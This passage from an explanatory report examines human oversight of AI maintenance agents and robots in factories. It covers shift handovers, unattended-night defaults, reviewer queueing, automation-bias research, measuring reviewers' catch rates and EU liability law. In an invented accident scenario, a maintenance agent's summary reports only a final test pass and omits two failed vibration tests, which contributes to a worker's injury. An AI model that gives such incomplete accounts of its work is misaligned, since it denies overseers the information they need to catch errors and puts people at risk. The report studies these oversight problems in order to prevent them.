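Maintenance robots could cause the same kind of jam in a sub-fab's narrow aisles, perhaps blocking the technician coming to help. Each robot therefore needs a place to wait where it won't block people or other robots, and someone on duty needs the authority to move it. Not every remote worker should have that authority. At Waymo, only a US-based response team can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

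### What the person needs to know

A technician who takes over halfway through a job has not seen the earlier steps. CHAP lists what one worker should pass to another at the end of a shift: summaries of the tasks, their current status, the next action, anything blocking it and the rules in force. The tasks are transferred only when the receiving person accepts them.

A repair calls for more physical detail. For a robot that has jammed while changing the pump's bearings, the handover might contain:

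- **State of the machine:** Pump isolated and rotor at rest. Cover loose on one side. Robot stopped with its wrench on the sixth bolt and its motors still powered.
- **Work so far:** Five bolts removed. Three attempts on the sixth, which did not turn at 38 newton-metres.
- **Suspended protections:** Low-pressure alarm switched off at 01:40 for the repair. Gate interlock working.
- **Time left:** Nitrogen is keeping moisture out of the open pipe and will run out at about 04:10.

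The suspended protections are probably the most dangerous item to leave out of the handover, because a technician who does not know that an alarm is off may think its silence means nothing is wrong. The handover should also separate what a sensor measured from what the agent concluded. "Rotor at rest" may mean that a sensor detected no rotation, or only that the agent sent a stop command.

Starting the handover early helps too, at least in customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that employees could often rescue chats the AI agent couldn't handle, though this took extra time. They were much less effective once the customer had become upset. Interventions worked well when employees stepped in before the software alerted them. A maintenance technician likewise has more options when a bolt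 is only tight than after the robot has rounded off its head.

### An unattended night

Suppose nobody is in the building when the vacuum pump's vibration rises. A remote reviewer covers this plant and several others, and two technicians are on call at home. The table shows the defaults that apply if none of them answers. Engineers have approved each one in advance.

| Time | What happens | Who should act | Time limit | Default |
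|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:04 | Vibration reaches 3.2 mm/s and raises an alarm. The agent sends the inspection robot for a thermal image. | The agent | 02:10 | Escalate with the readings available |
| 02:10 | The housing is hot, but the agent cannot rule out a blocked exhaust. It asks to stop the pump once the chamber is empty. | Remote reviewer | 02:35 | Load no more wafers and call a technician |
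| 02:35 | The request expires. The wafers in the chamber finish processing, and no more go in. | First technician | 02:50 | Call the second technician |
| 02:50 | The system calls the second technician and sends the same handover. | Second technician | 03:05 | Shut down the pump |
| 03:05 | An ordinary controller closes the process gas, purges the empty chamber and stops the pump. | Nobody | None | Stay stopped until a person releases the pump |
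| 07:00 | The day shift arrives, reads the record and decides whether to isolate and open the pump. | Day supervisor | Set by the supervisor | Stay stopped |

If the vibration passes its danger limit at any point, the controller goes straight to the shutdown without waiting for a reply.

The plant loses production from 02:35 to 07:00, which costs about $17,700 at the $4,000 an hour used earlier. If a seized pump would cost $200,000, this loss is worth accepting when the chance of a seizure before morning is more than about 9%. For a less valuable product or a sturdier pump, the engineers might choose reduced speed as the final default.

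Answering the phone should not postpone the default action. If the first technician picks up at 02:44 and promises to look at the readings, the 03:05 shutdown should still go ahead unless the technician makes a decision by then. Otherwise the shutdown won't happen if the technician falls asleep again. A technician who decides to come in may also need 40 minutes to arrive, so the plant has to count from when someone can work on the pump, not from when someone answers.

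### One reviewer and many robots

The timeline gives the remote reviewer 25 minutes. Whether that is enough depends on how many other calls are waiting. Suppose each robot calls for help every four hours and each call takes five minutes on average. In the standard model of a queue with one server, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a call is:

average wait = λ / [μ(μ − λ)]

Here λ is the number of calls arriving per hour, and μ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour, which is 12. With 20 robots there are five calls an hour, so the wait is 5/(12 × 7) of an hour, or 3.6 minutes.

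| Robots | Calls per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait | Calls that wait more than 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 42% | 3.6 minutes | 2% |
| 30 | 7.5 | 63% | 8.3 minutes | 10% |
| 40 | 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 36% |
| 45 | 11.25 | 94% | 75 minutes | 69% |
| 48 | 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

Doubling the number of robots from 20 to 40 makes the average wait seven times as long. Waits stay short because the reviewer is idle 58% of the time, so a manager who cuts that idle time to save money would lengthen them. With 40 robots, a second reviewer would cut the average wait from 25 minutes to about one.

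In the model, calls arrive at random and at the same rate however long the queue gets. But a robot already waiting for help cannot call again, so if each robot works for four hours between calls, the average wait with 40 robots is closer to 13 minutes. The length of each call matters more. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand a half-finished repair, even 12 robots will take up all of the reviewer's time.

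Simultaneous faults cause longer waits than the table shows, because its figures are based on calls arriving independently. If a cooling failure stops all 20 robots at once, the last one waits 95 minutes, and the average wait is 47.5 minutes instead of 3.6. Such failures may hardly change the average number of calls per month, so a plant that plans its staffing from monthly totals will not anticipate these waits. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw and Hampshire, 2019) develops a staffing method for remote support of driverless vehicles that allows for requests arriving in batches.

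Goodall (2024) gives an extreme case in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*. If every vehicle in the United States drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support them all. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at an average moment. If an event made all of them request help at once, Boston alone would need nearly eight times as many operators as the whole country normally would.

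Hiring enough people for such peaks is seldom practical. A plant can do more by grouping related calls, as it would group alarms, and by first answering those with the least time left. Waymo responded to the San Francisco backlog by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can act more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks during events in which the software may be least reliable.

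### Real ratios of robots to people

The available ratios of machines to people come from warehouses and driverless taxis. Plus One Robotics sells software for robot arms that pick items out of containers. Robotics 24/7 reports that an arm requests human help when the software's confidence is below a threshold. In the company's *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a remote worker says that one person can control 20 or more robots. This is the company's own claim, and the requests can be very simple, such as looking at a picture of a container and clicking "Empty".

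Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The whole fleet is never on the road at once, so each assistant covers fewer moving cars than that. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, and if the cars average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 are driving at a typical moment, or 17 per assistant. The assistants answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously.

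Neither ratio is a safe basis for staffing a factory, because the number of robots one person can handle depends on how often they call for help and how long each call lasts. All seven companies in the Markey investigation refused to disclose how often their cars need help. A factory would have to measure the number and length of its own calls during a trial, including those from nights when several machines failed together.

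### When the maintenance robot breaks down

A maintenance robot that fails inside another machine puts both out of service. Its arm may keep a cover open or block a valve that the machine needs to reach a safe state. Before the robot goes in, the work order should therefore include a way to get it out. A technician might need a brake release that works without power, a tool that detaches from the wrist, and a lifting point still within reach when the arm is inside. If the only way to remove the robot is to dismantle the machine around it, sending it in is effectively irreversible and should require approval.

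A miscalibrated robot may be harder to deal with because it doesn't alert anyone. If a knock has moved its camera by two millimetres, the robot may fit every part slightly off centre and still report success. To catch this, a plant can have the robot touch a fixed target before each job, and again after any collision or tool change. If the robot misses the target, someone has to inspect every machine it has worked on since it last passed the check.

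A plant that automates repairs to save labour also has to repair the robots that do them and give them routine maintenance. Control Global's *Industrial robot fleet management* (2024) advises companies to monitor their robots, plan for abnormal situations and keep the necessary parts in stock or quickly available.

### Robots that repair robots

Other robots could do some of this work. In *Theory of Self-maintaining Robots*, Shi (2021) proposes teams of mobile robots that diagnose and replace each other's failed modules. The design is for places such as nuclear disposal sites, where radioactive contamination makes it undesirable to take a robot out for repair. It includes a method for choosing how much redundancy to build in, and people can still reconfigure the robots by hand when they get the chance. The thesis presents theory and calculations but does not report on robots working in a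 factory.

Schomaker and colleagues imagine mobile maintenance robots looking after fixed production robots. Human operators would become trainers and build up a library of corrective actions that all the maintenance robots share. The researchers expect this to reduce the need for human intervention but not end it.

A chain of robots needs an outside check because each robot can pass on its errors. Suppose one robot's torque sensor reads 10% high, and the plant uses that robot to calibrate another. The second robot will also read 10% high, so comparing their readings won't reveal the error. Small random errors also build up. If each calibration adds a typical error of 1%, a robot at the end of 25 successive calibrations will typically be off by about 5%, because the combined error from independent calibrations grows with the square root of their number.

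The check has to use something that no robot in the chain has adjusted. For torque, the separate test rig described earlier would work if an outside laboratory calibrates it. For the repair itself, a technician could inspect some of the repaired robots, using a list of faults that does not come from the robots' own software. A longer chain does not remove this need. If every ten robots require one repair robot, 100 maintenance robots need ten repair robots, those ten need one more, and a person has to repair that one.

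Technicians may have little work to do on average. Suppose 40 maintenance robots run continuously, each breaks down once every 1,000 hours, and a technician takes four hours to repair one. Technicians would then handle about 6.7 breakdowns a week, which is 27 hours of work. If repair robots handle 80% of the breakdowns and the rest are harder and take eight hours each, technicians have about 11 hours of work a week.

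If someone must always be available to take over failed jobs, a plant needs about five people, even if the work would fill only a quarter of one person's time. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and holidays and illness raise that to about five. On-call duty from home costs less than a night shift, but all five still need training and regular practice, since people lose manual skills they seldom use.

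The plant also has to plan for a failure that affects every robot at once. If a faulty software update disables all 40 and each needs four hours of work, five technicians working eight-hour shifts would need four full days to fix them. The same technicians would also have to service the production machines by hand during those days. A plant without enough people for both should decide beforehand which machines it will leave stopped.

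## How well people supervise automation that usually works

The approval gates and night calls described so far work only if somebody notices when the automation is wrong, and noticing gets harder as the automation improves. A supervisor who has approved 200 correct repairs has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. A technician who hasn't changed a bearing for a year will also be slower at it when the robot fails. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from laboratory simulations, control rooms and hospitals, and very little from maintenance.

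### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a process can make the work left to people harder. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her paper draws on other researchers' experiments and reports none of its own.

She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. In maintenance, a robot might take the clean bolts and leave the seized ones to the technician. People then face the hardest cases with less practice, because they used to practice on the easy ones.

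Physical skills deteriorate without use. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and can't tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. A fab could have the same problem if its first maintenance supervisors are former technicians and their successors are not.

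Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without thinking about them. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a controller speeds up a worn pump to keep the pressure steady, the pressure display won't show the problem until the pump can go no faster.

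Checking the automation's decisions is no easier, because a company installs the computer to make better or faster decisions than the operator who must then check them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Her argument combines three effects. The supervisor may fail to notice a problem, accept wrong advice, or lose the skill to take over. Psychologists call the second effect automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The effects need different remedies. A louder alarm might help a supervisor who missed a hot bearing, but not one who believed a wrong diagnosis.

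### When the automation fails

The broadest evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Linda Onnasch. It tested whether more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. "More" automation meant that the machine took over later stages of the task, such as choosing an action, or did more within a stage.

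As predicted, routine performance tended to be better with more automation, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 across the experiments. Performance after the automation broke down, which nine experiments measured, tended to be worse, with an average correlation of −0.34. The trade-off was sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action, where the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. For the vacuum pump, that comparison is roughly between an agent that lists possible causes and one that recommends replacing the bearings.

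These correlations show how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and most of the others used students.

One of the 18 experiments resembles maintenance fairly closely. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, the students had to find the cause, send a repair order, and control the affected system by hand during the one-minute repair. A quarter of them worked unaided, and the rest had an aid that diagnosed each fault. For some students, the aid also recommended actions or carried them out once the student agreed.

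During the test, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row. Students who had it diagnosed nearly all of these faults correctly, while the unaided group diagnosed 91% correctly. The aid's nineteenth diagnosis was wrong, and 18 of the 42 students who had the aid (43%) followed it. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The researchers had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it, and most did. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. But they spent no longer than usual on each reading, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some had looked at the numbers without taking them in. A second experiment, with 88 students, suggested that some people do this, and that others skip checks or see the contradiction but trust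 the aid anyway.

The first experiment also found a small loss of skill. After the researchers took the aid away, students diagnosed faults as well as before. Those who had controlled the system by hand during repairs had become better at manual control, but those whose aid had controlled it for them had not.

Like maintenance technicians, the students had to turn a diagnosis into a repair order. But their evidence was unusually clear, because the readings always contradicted the wrong diagnosis. On a real pump, the readings may fit several causes, which would make errors harder to catch. An experienced technician, though, might do better than a student with one day's training.

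### Recent studies of AI advice

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could barely tell the two apart. The wrong suggestions did no measurable harm, because people working without help got only 19% of those questions right. This resembles Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks, since the questions left to people were hard for the AI and many were hard for people too.

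Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and participants recruited online performed on an educational task. People made more errors with wrong AI suggestions than with no AI, and the online participants were more susceptible overall. But when the AI explained its reasoning in words without highlighting the evidence, the tutors had no significant advantage. A maintenance agent's written diagnosis is a similar kind of advice.

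Reliance can also grow with repetition. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that over-reliance increased even when people used an AI only in short sessions spread over a longer period. Tiredness is therefore unlikely to fully explain the increase.

Industrial studies are fewer and often don't measure how well people supervise automation. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard for industrial decisions, but it measured how willing participants said they were to rely on each, not whether they accepted wrong advice. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) put 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One of the four groups had AI support, and the study examined whether operators' behaviour could predict correct responses to alarms.

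In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), workers from an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. They did better when the AI marked the relevant part of the image with a heatmap than when it gave only a verdict. This is more encouraging than the earlier evidence on explanations, perhaps because a worker can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a scratch, a quick check that isn't possible for a bearing inside a closed pump.

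### The case for leaving reliable automation alone

Supervisors can rely on automation too little as well as too much. According to *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0* (2022), earlier research repeatedly found that decision-makers refuse to follow the advice of predictive maintenance systems. If supervisors ignore correct warnings, the plant pays for the system and still has the breakdowns.

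The laboratory results also may not apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and the expected drop in performance after a failure did not appear. In a separate response to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in a real plant.

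Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study had tested the wrong failure, because a valve in the plant failed while the software that guided the crews kept working. They added that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the operators' own ratings suggested they were more out of the loop with more automation. But they accepted that the effect's relevance to real work "remains an open issue".

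Both results could hold in maintenance. If the pump's bearings fail and the agent diagnoses the failure correctly, the supervisor is in much the same position as the nuclear crews, and more automation probably helps. If the exhaust is blocked but the agent diagnoses a bearing failure, the supervisor is in the position of Manzey's students.

Even those students did better overall with the aid, averaging about 0.4 wrong diagnoses each over all 19 faults, compared with about 1.7 for the unaided group. The aid would have done more harm than good only if an error on the nineteenth fault were at least four and a half times as harmful as an error on an ordinary one. Such a difference is quite possible in a factory, where one wrong repair may waste an afternoon and another may release gas.

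Human intervention can also add errors. Suppose a reviewer catches a share d of wrong proposals and rejects a share r of correct ones, and each rejection of a correct proposal leads to a wrong action. If every error the reviewer catches leads to a correct repair, review reduces the total number of errors only when the automation's error rate is above:

r/(d + r)

With the earlier figures of 60% for d and 5% for r, this is 7.7%. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time would therefore make fewer errors without the reviewer. The gate might still be worth having, because the errors it prevents may be far more serious than those it adds. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

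### What makes supervision succeed or fail

A more reliable agent makes fewer errors, which weakens the case for review but also makes each error harder to notice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Fault diagnosis is a different task from visual search, but the result suggests that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors in normal work than in a trial with many errors.

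People need time to understand a situation before they can judge it. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A remote reviewer woken at two in the morning has had no such preparation. Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response necessary for failures that develop within seconds.

The reviewer also needs to see the raw evidence, not just the agent's interpretation of it, and has to pay attention to it. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. An automated aid improved the pilots' decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response as well as identifying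 the icing. A technician standing beside the pump could likewise trust the agent when it is wrong, despite contrary evidence from the pump itself.

Human review is most valuable when errors have serious consequences and are not too rare, and when the reviewer has time and an independent way to tell whether the agent is right. It adds least when a reliable agent makes minor, reversible decisions and the reviewer can see only the agent's own summary.

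### Remedies

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. The evidence for this is mixed. In Manzey's experiment, the students who kept controlling the system by hand improved at it, but the experiment covered only a few hours. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI for some examinations. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. But the doctors were still doing many examinations unaided, which suggests that some manual work may not be enough to preserve a skill. A fab could have technicians service one chamber in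 five by hand and compare the results over time.

Simulator drills are standard in aviation and nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a database of licensed operators' training scenarios to study their performance. Drills should include agent failures as well as machine failures. In earlier laboratory studies that Manzey and colleagues review, between 21% and 75% of participants followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to skip checks. For the pump, a drill might present a confident diagnosis of worn bearings when the real fault is a blocked exhaust. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

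Airport security inserts known faults into real work. Threat image projection software adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals the test. The method has long been used in the field, though screening bags differs a lot from approving repairs. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, had to include enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance, but not so many that participants lost trust. If an agent is wrong 2% of the time, adding one false work order for every 50 real ones would roughly double the errors that reviewers see. The plant should tell reviewers immediately after each test that the error was planted, so that they don't blame the agent.

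Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of several designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's answer. Together, they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) also notes that such measures often make a system less pleasant to use. The participants in the 2021 study chose ingredients for meals, so the benefit for technicians is uncertain. A supervisor could look at the vibration trace and thermal photograph, choose a likely cause, and only then open the agent's ranking. This takes time, so it suits irreversible steps better than orders for parts.

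The evidence for limiting approvals per hour is indirect. Attention falls during long periods of watching, and a reviewer with two minutes for a six-minute check has to skip something. A plant could time some thorough reviews and set the limit from those. At six minutes each, a reviewer could do at most ten an hour, with no breaks. Requests beyond the limit would have to wait, with the queueing delays described earlier, or fall back on a safe default. A limit also won't stop reviewers from growing more reliant on the automation over weeks, as people did in the short sessions described above.

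### Measuring the catch rate

The share of errors a reviewer catches is meaningful only alongside the share of correct proposals they reject, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly counts both accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice as failures. Asking supervisors how much they trust the agent does not measure either kind of failure.

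Inserting false proposals is the most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors, because the plant already knows the right answer. These proposals should come from real past mistakes, arrive through the normal queue at all hours, and include some that are hard to spot. The plant should also record why the reviewer rejected each one, since someone who refuses a false bearing diagnosis because the part is out of stock has not caught the error.

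Measuring the catch rate takes more tests than a manager might expect. If reviewers catch 24 of 40 inserted faults, the estimated rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%. In the earlier cost example, the approval gate paid for itself only above a catch rate of about 55%, so 40 tests would be too few to decide whether to keep it. The plant would need roughly 350 if the measured rate stayed at 60%. A single plant may need to pool results from several reviewers or sites, which hides differences between reviewers.

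Real errors can provide a second estimate of the catch rate. Suppose another engineer reviews a random sample of past proposals, without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, and finds ten that were wrong. If the first reviewer had rejected six of those ten, the estimated catch rate is about 60%. This estimate will usually be too high, because both people tend to miss the same difficult errors.

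*Adjust for Trust* (2025) shows how to separate poor diagnosis from over-reliance. Participants decided first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The study measured how often people switched to a wrong AI answer and how often they rejected a right one. A factory could test its supervisors the same way with a sample of old cases. Supervisors who identify the right cause and then abandon it need a different remedy from those who never identify it.

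Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes researchers' advice to evaluate people and algorithms together, with the technology performing well, moderately and badly. A catch rate from a week when the agent worked well may not apply after a bad software update. A plant also should not infer attention from a log of the screens a reviewer opened, because 11 of the students in Manzey's study opened everything they needed and still got the answer wrong.

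### What a 99% approval rate means

When reviewers approve 99% of an agent's proposals, the rate alone does not show that the agent is excellent or that nobody is reading the requests. In each of these invented plants, reviewers reject ten proposals out of 1,000.

| Plant | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals caught | Correct proposals rejected | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
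| Good agent, careless reviewers | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Poor agent, careless reviewers | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

A validator that removes bad proposals before anyone sees them will also raise the approval rate, even if people review just as carefully as before. Pressure from managers may raise it too. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports an experiment by two German business schools in which managers wanted staff to follow AI advice even when it was poor. A supervisor who expects to be blamed for stopping a line, but not for approving a machine's mistake, has a reason to approve regardless of the evidence.

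The approval rate does rule out a poor agent with careful reviewers. If 100 proposals in 1,000 were wrong and the reviewers caught 90 of them, the approval rate could be at most 91%. A manager who wants to tell the three plants in the table apart has to find out how many proposals were wrong, by inserting known faults, having proposals reviewed a second time, or checking what technicians found when they opened the machines.

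## Who answers for a failed repair

Suppose a robot arm changes the bearings in a vacuum pump. Its torque sensor reads 10% high, so the arm leaves the bolts on the bearing cover too loose. The pump fails its vibration test twice and passes on the third try. The maintenance agent's summary mentions only the pass. The supervisor, who has already answered 30 requests that night, takes 50 seconds to approve the pump's return to service. Three weeks later the cover works loose, and hot oil burns a technician who is reading a gauge beside the pump.

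Six parties had a part in this invented accident. The table sets out what each could reasonably have done, whatever the law requires.

| Party | What it should have done | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's maker | Design the robot to detect a drifting torque sensor, and explain how to test it | The sensor drifted without a warning |
| Agent's supplier | Make the agent report every test, including failures | The summary left out two failed tests |
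| Integrator, which connected the robot, the agent and the pump | Put the test results themselves on the approval screen | The screen showed only the agent's summary |
| Factory owner | Give supervisors enough time, information and authority to refuse | One person had to answer 31 requests |
| Maintenance contractor | Check the robot on a separate test rig every week | It had skipped the check for a month |
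| Supervisor | Read the request and refuse if anything was unclear | The supervisor did not ask for the test results |

A test-rig check or a complete summary would probably have prevented the injury. The supervisor could have prevented it only by asking for data that was not on the screen.

### EU rules for the machines

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will replace the directive that now governs new machines. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, design it to meet health and safety requirements, and keep the technical documents for at least ten years.

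The manufacturer of a repair cell may be a different company from the one whose name is on the robot. A bare robot arm is usually "partly completed machinery", because it cannot do a particular job until somebody adds a tool and a program. The integrator who turns it into a repair cell is then the manufacturer of the finished machine, and so is a factory that builds a cell for its own use. Replacing a pump's bearings with identical ones does not make anyone a manufacturer. A later change makes someone a manufacturer only if the original maker did not plan for it, it adds to the danger, and it requires certain new protective measures, such as guards that involve changing the safety controls.

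The Machinery Regulation has rules on supervising "autonomous mobile machinery", which travels and works without an operator's constant involvement. A walking inspection robot would probably qualify. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the machine must be unable to operate when the function is off. The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.

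None of this would have helped the technician. A robot arm in a fixed bay is not mobile, and the supervision rules cover the robot's own movements, not the quality of its repairs. A more general requirement, that a fault in a machine's controls must not lead to a hazardous situation, comes closer to applying. A lawyer could argue that the faulty torque sensor led to one. But the hazard appeared three weeks later in a different machine, and it is unclear from the text whether the requirement covers that.

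Other requirements address the supervisor's problem more directly. Designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and machines with self-evolving behaviour must, where relevant, communicate what they will do and why in a form operators can understand. But these rules apply to machinery, and the incomplete summary came from a separate agent.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning at work, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose maker trained it with machine learning and then froze the program. A self-evolving machine must keep to its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while it learns. A robot that gradually learned to use less torque could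 therefore breach the regulation, though a drifting sensor involves no learning.

### Machinery and the AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, reserves its main duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to monitor them, keep their logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

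The supervisor in the pump case lacked several of these things. But in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped both articles from applying directly to machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the only parts of the AI Act that apply in full are the rule for classifying such systems, a new article on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, also describes the change as excluding the act's technical obligations.

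The Omnibus requires the European Commission to put equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, providers' logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Makers of high-risk machinery AI will therefore have to design for human oversight. The list does not include Article 26, so it does not oblige a factory to give the supervisor enough time or authority to carry out that oversight.

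The agent in the pump case would probably not be high-risk in any case. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Under its recitals, systems that only assist users, improve performance or automate work do not perform a safety function, and an agent that drafts work orders fits that description. The agent might still meet the second half of the definition, because its omission did endanger someone. But an AI component is high-risk under this route only if the product also needs assessment by an outside body, and an ordinary vacuum pump does not. A self-learning camera that stops a robot when it detects a person could meet both conditions.

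An agent may also become high-risk because of how it assigns work to staff. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes allocating work on the basis of people's behaviour or personal traits. This probably covers an agent that chooses technicians by scoring their past behaviour, but probably not one that sends a job to whichever technician holds the right certificate. If an agent is covered, Articles 14 and 26 would apply from 2 December 2027. The Act could therefore require more human oversight when an agent chooses a technician than when the same agent approves a pump.

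The provider of an ordinary maintenance agent and the factory that uses it must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", though the Omnibus removed any need to guarantee a particular level. Training supervisors to ask for failed test results would be a sensible way to comply, but the law does not specifically require it.

### Compensation under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, matters more to an injured technician. It imposes strict liability, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anybody was careless.

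The directive treats software as a product, including software supplied as a cloud service. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The agent's supplier can therefore be liable under the directive, even though the agent is outside the Machinery Regulation and is not high-risk under the AI Act. The robot's maker can also be liable, as can the integrator if it sold the finished system. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, according to the summary of the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

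A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court would consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. The technician's lawyers would have a fairly strong argument that the robot was defective, because its sensor drifted without warning. The case against the agent's supplier is harder, because the supplier could argue that the integrator should never have relied on a summary alone.

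To help a claimant with the technical difficulty, a court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* describes situations in which a court presumes that the product was defective, such as when the company fails to disclose relevant evidence or the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The company can try to rebut this presumption. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant must still show that the defect or link is likely.

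Suppliers also remain responsible for some changes after the sale. A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that arose later, unless the cause was a software update or a missing safety update within its control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a manufacturer still has control while it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. If the agent began omitting failed tests after a new model version in February, its supplier could not avoid liability just by showing that the version it delivered in January did not have this defect.

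The directive has limits that matter for maintenance:

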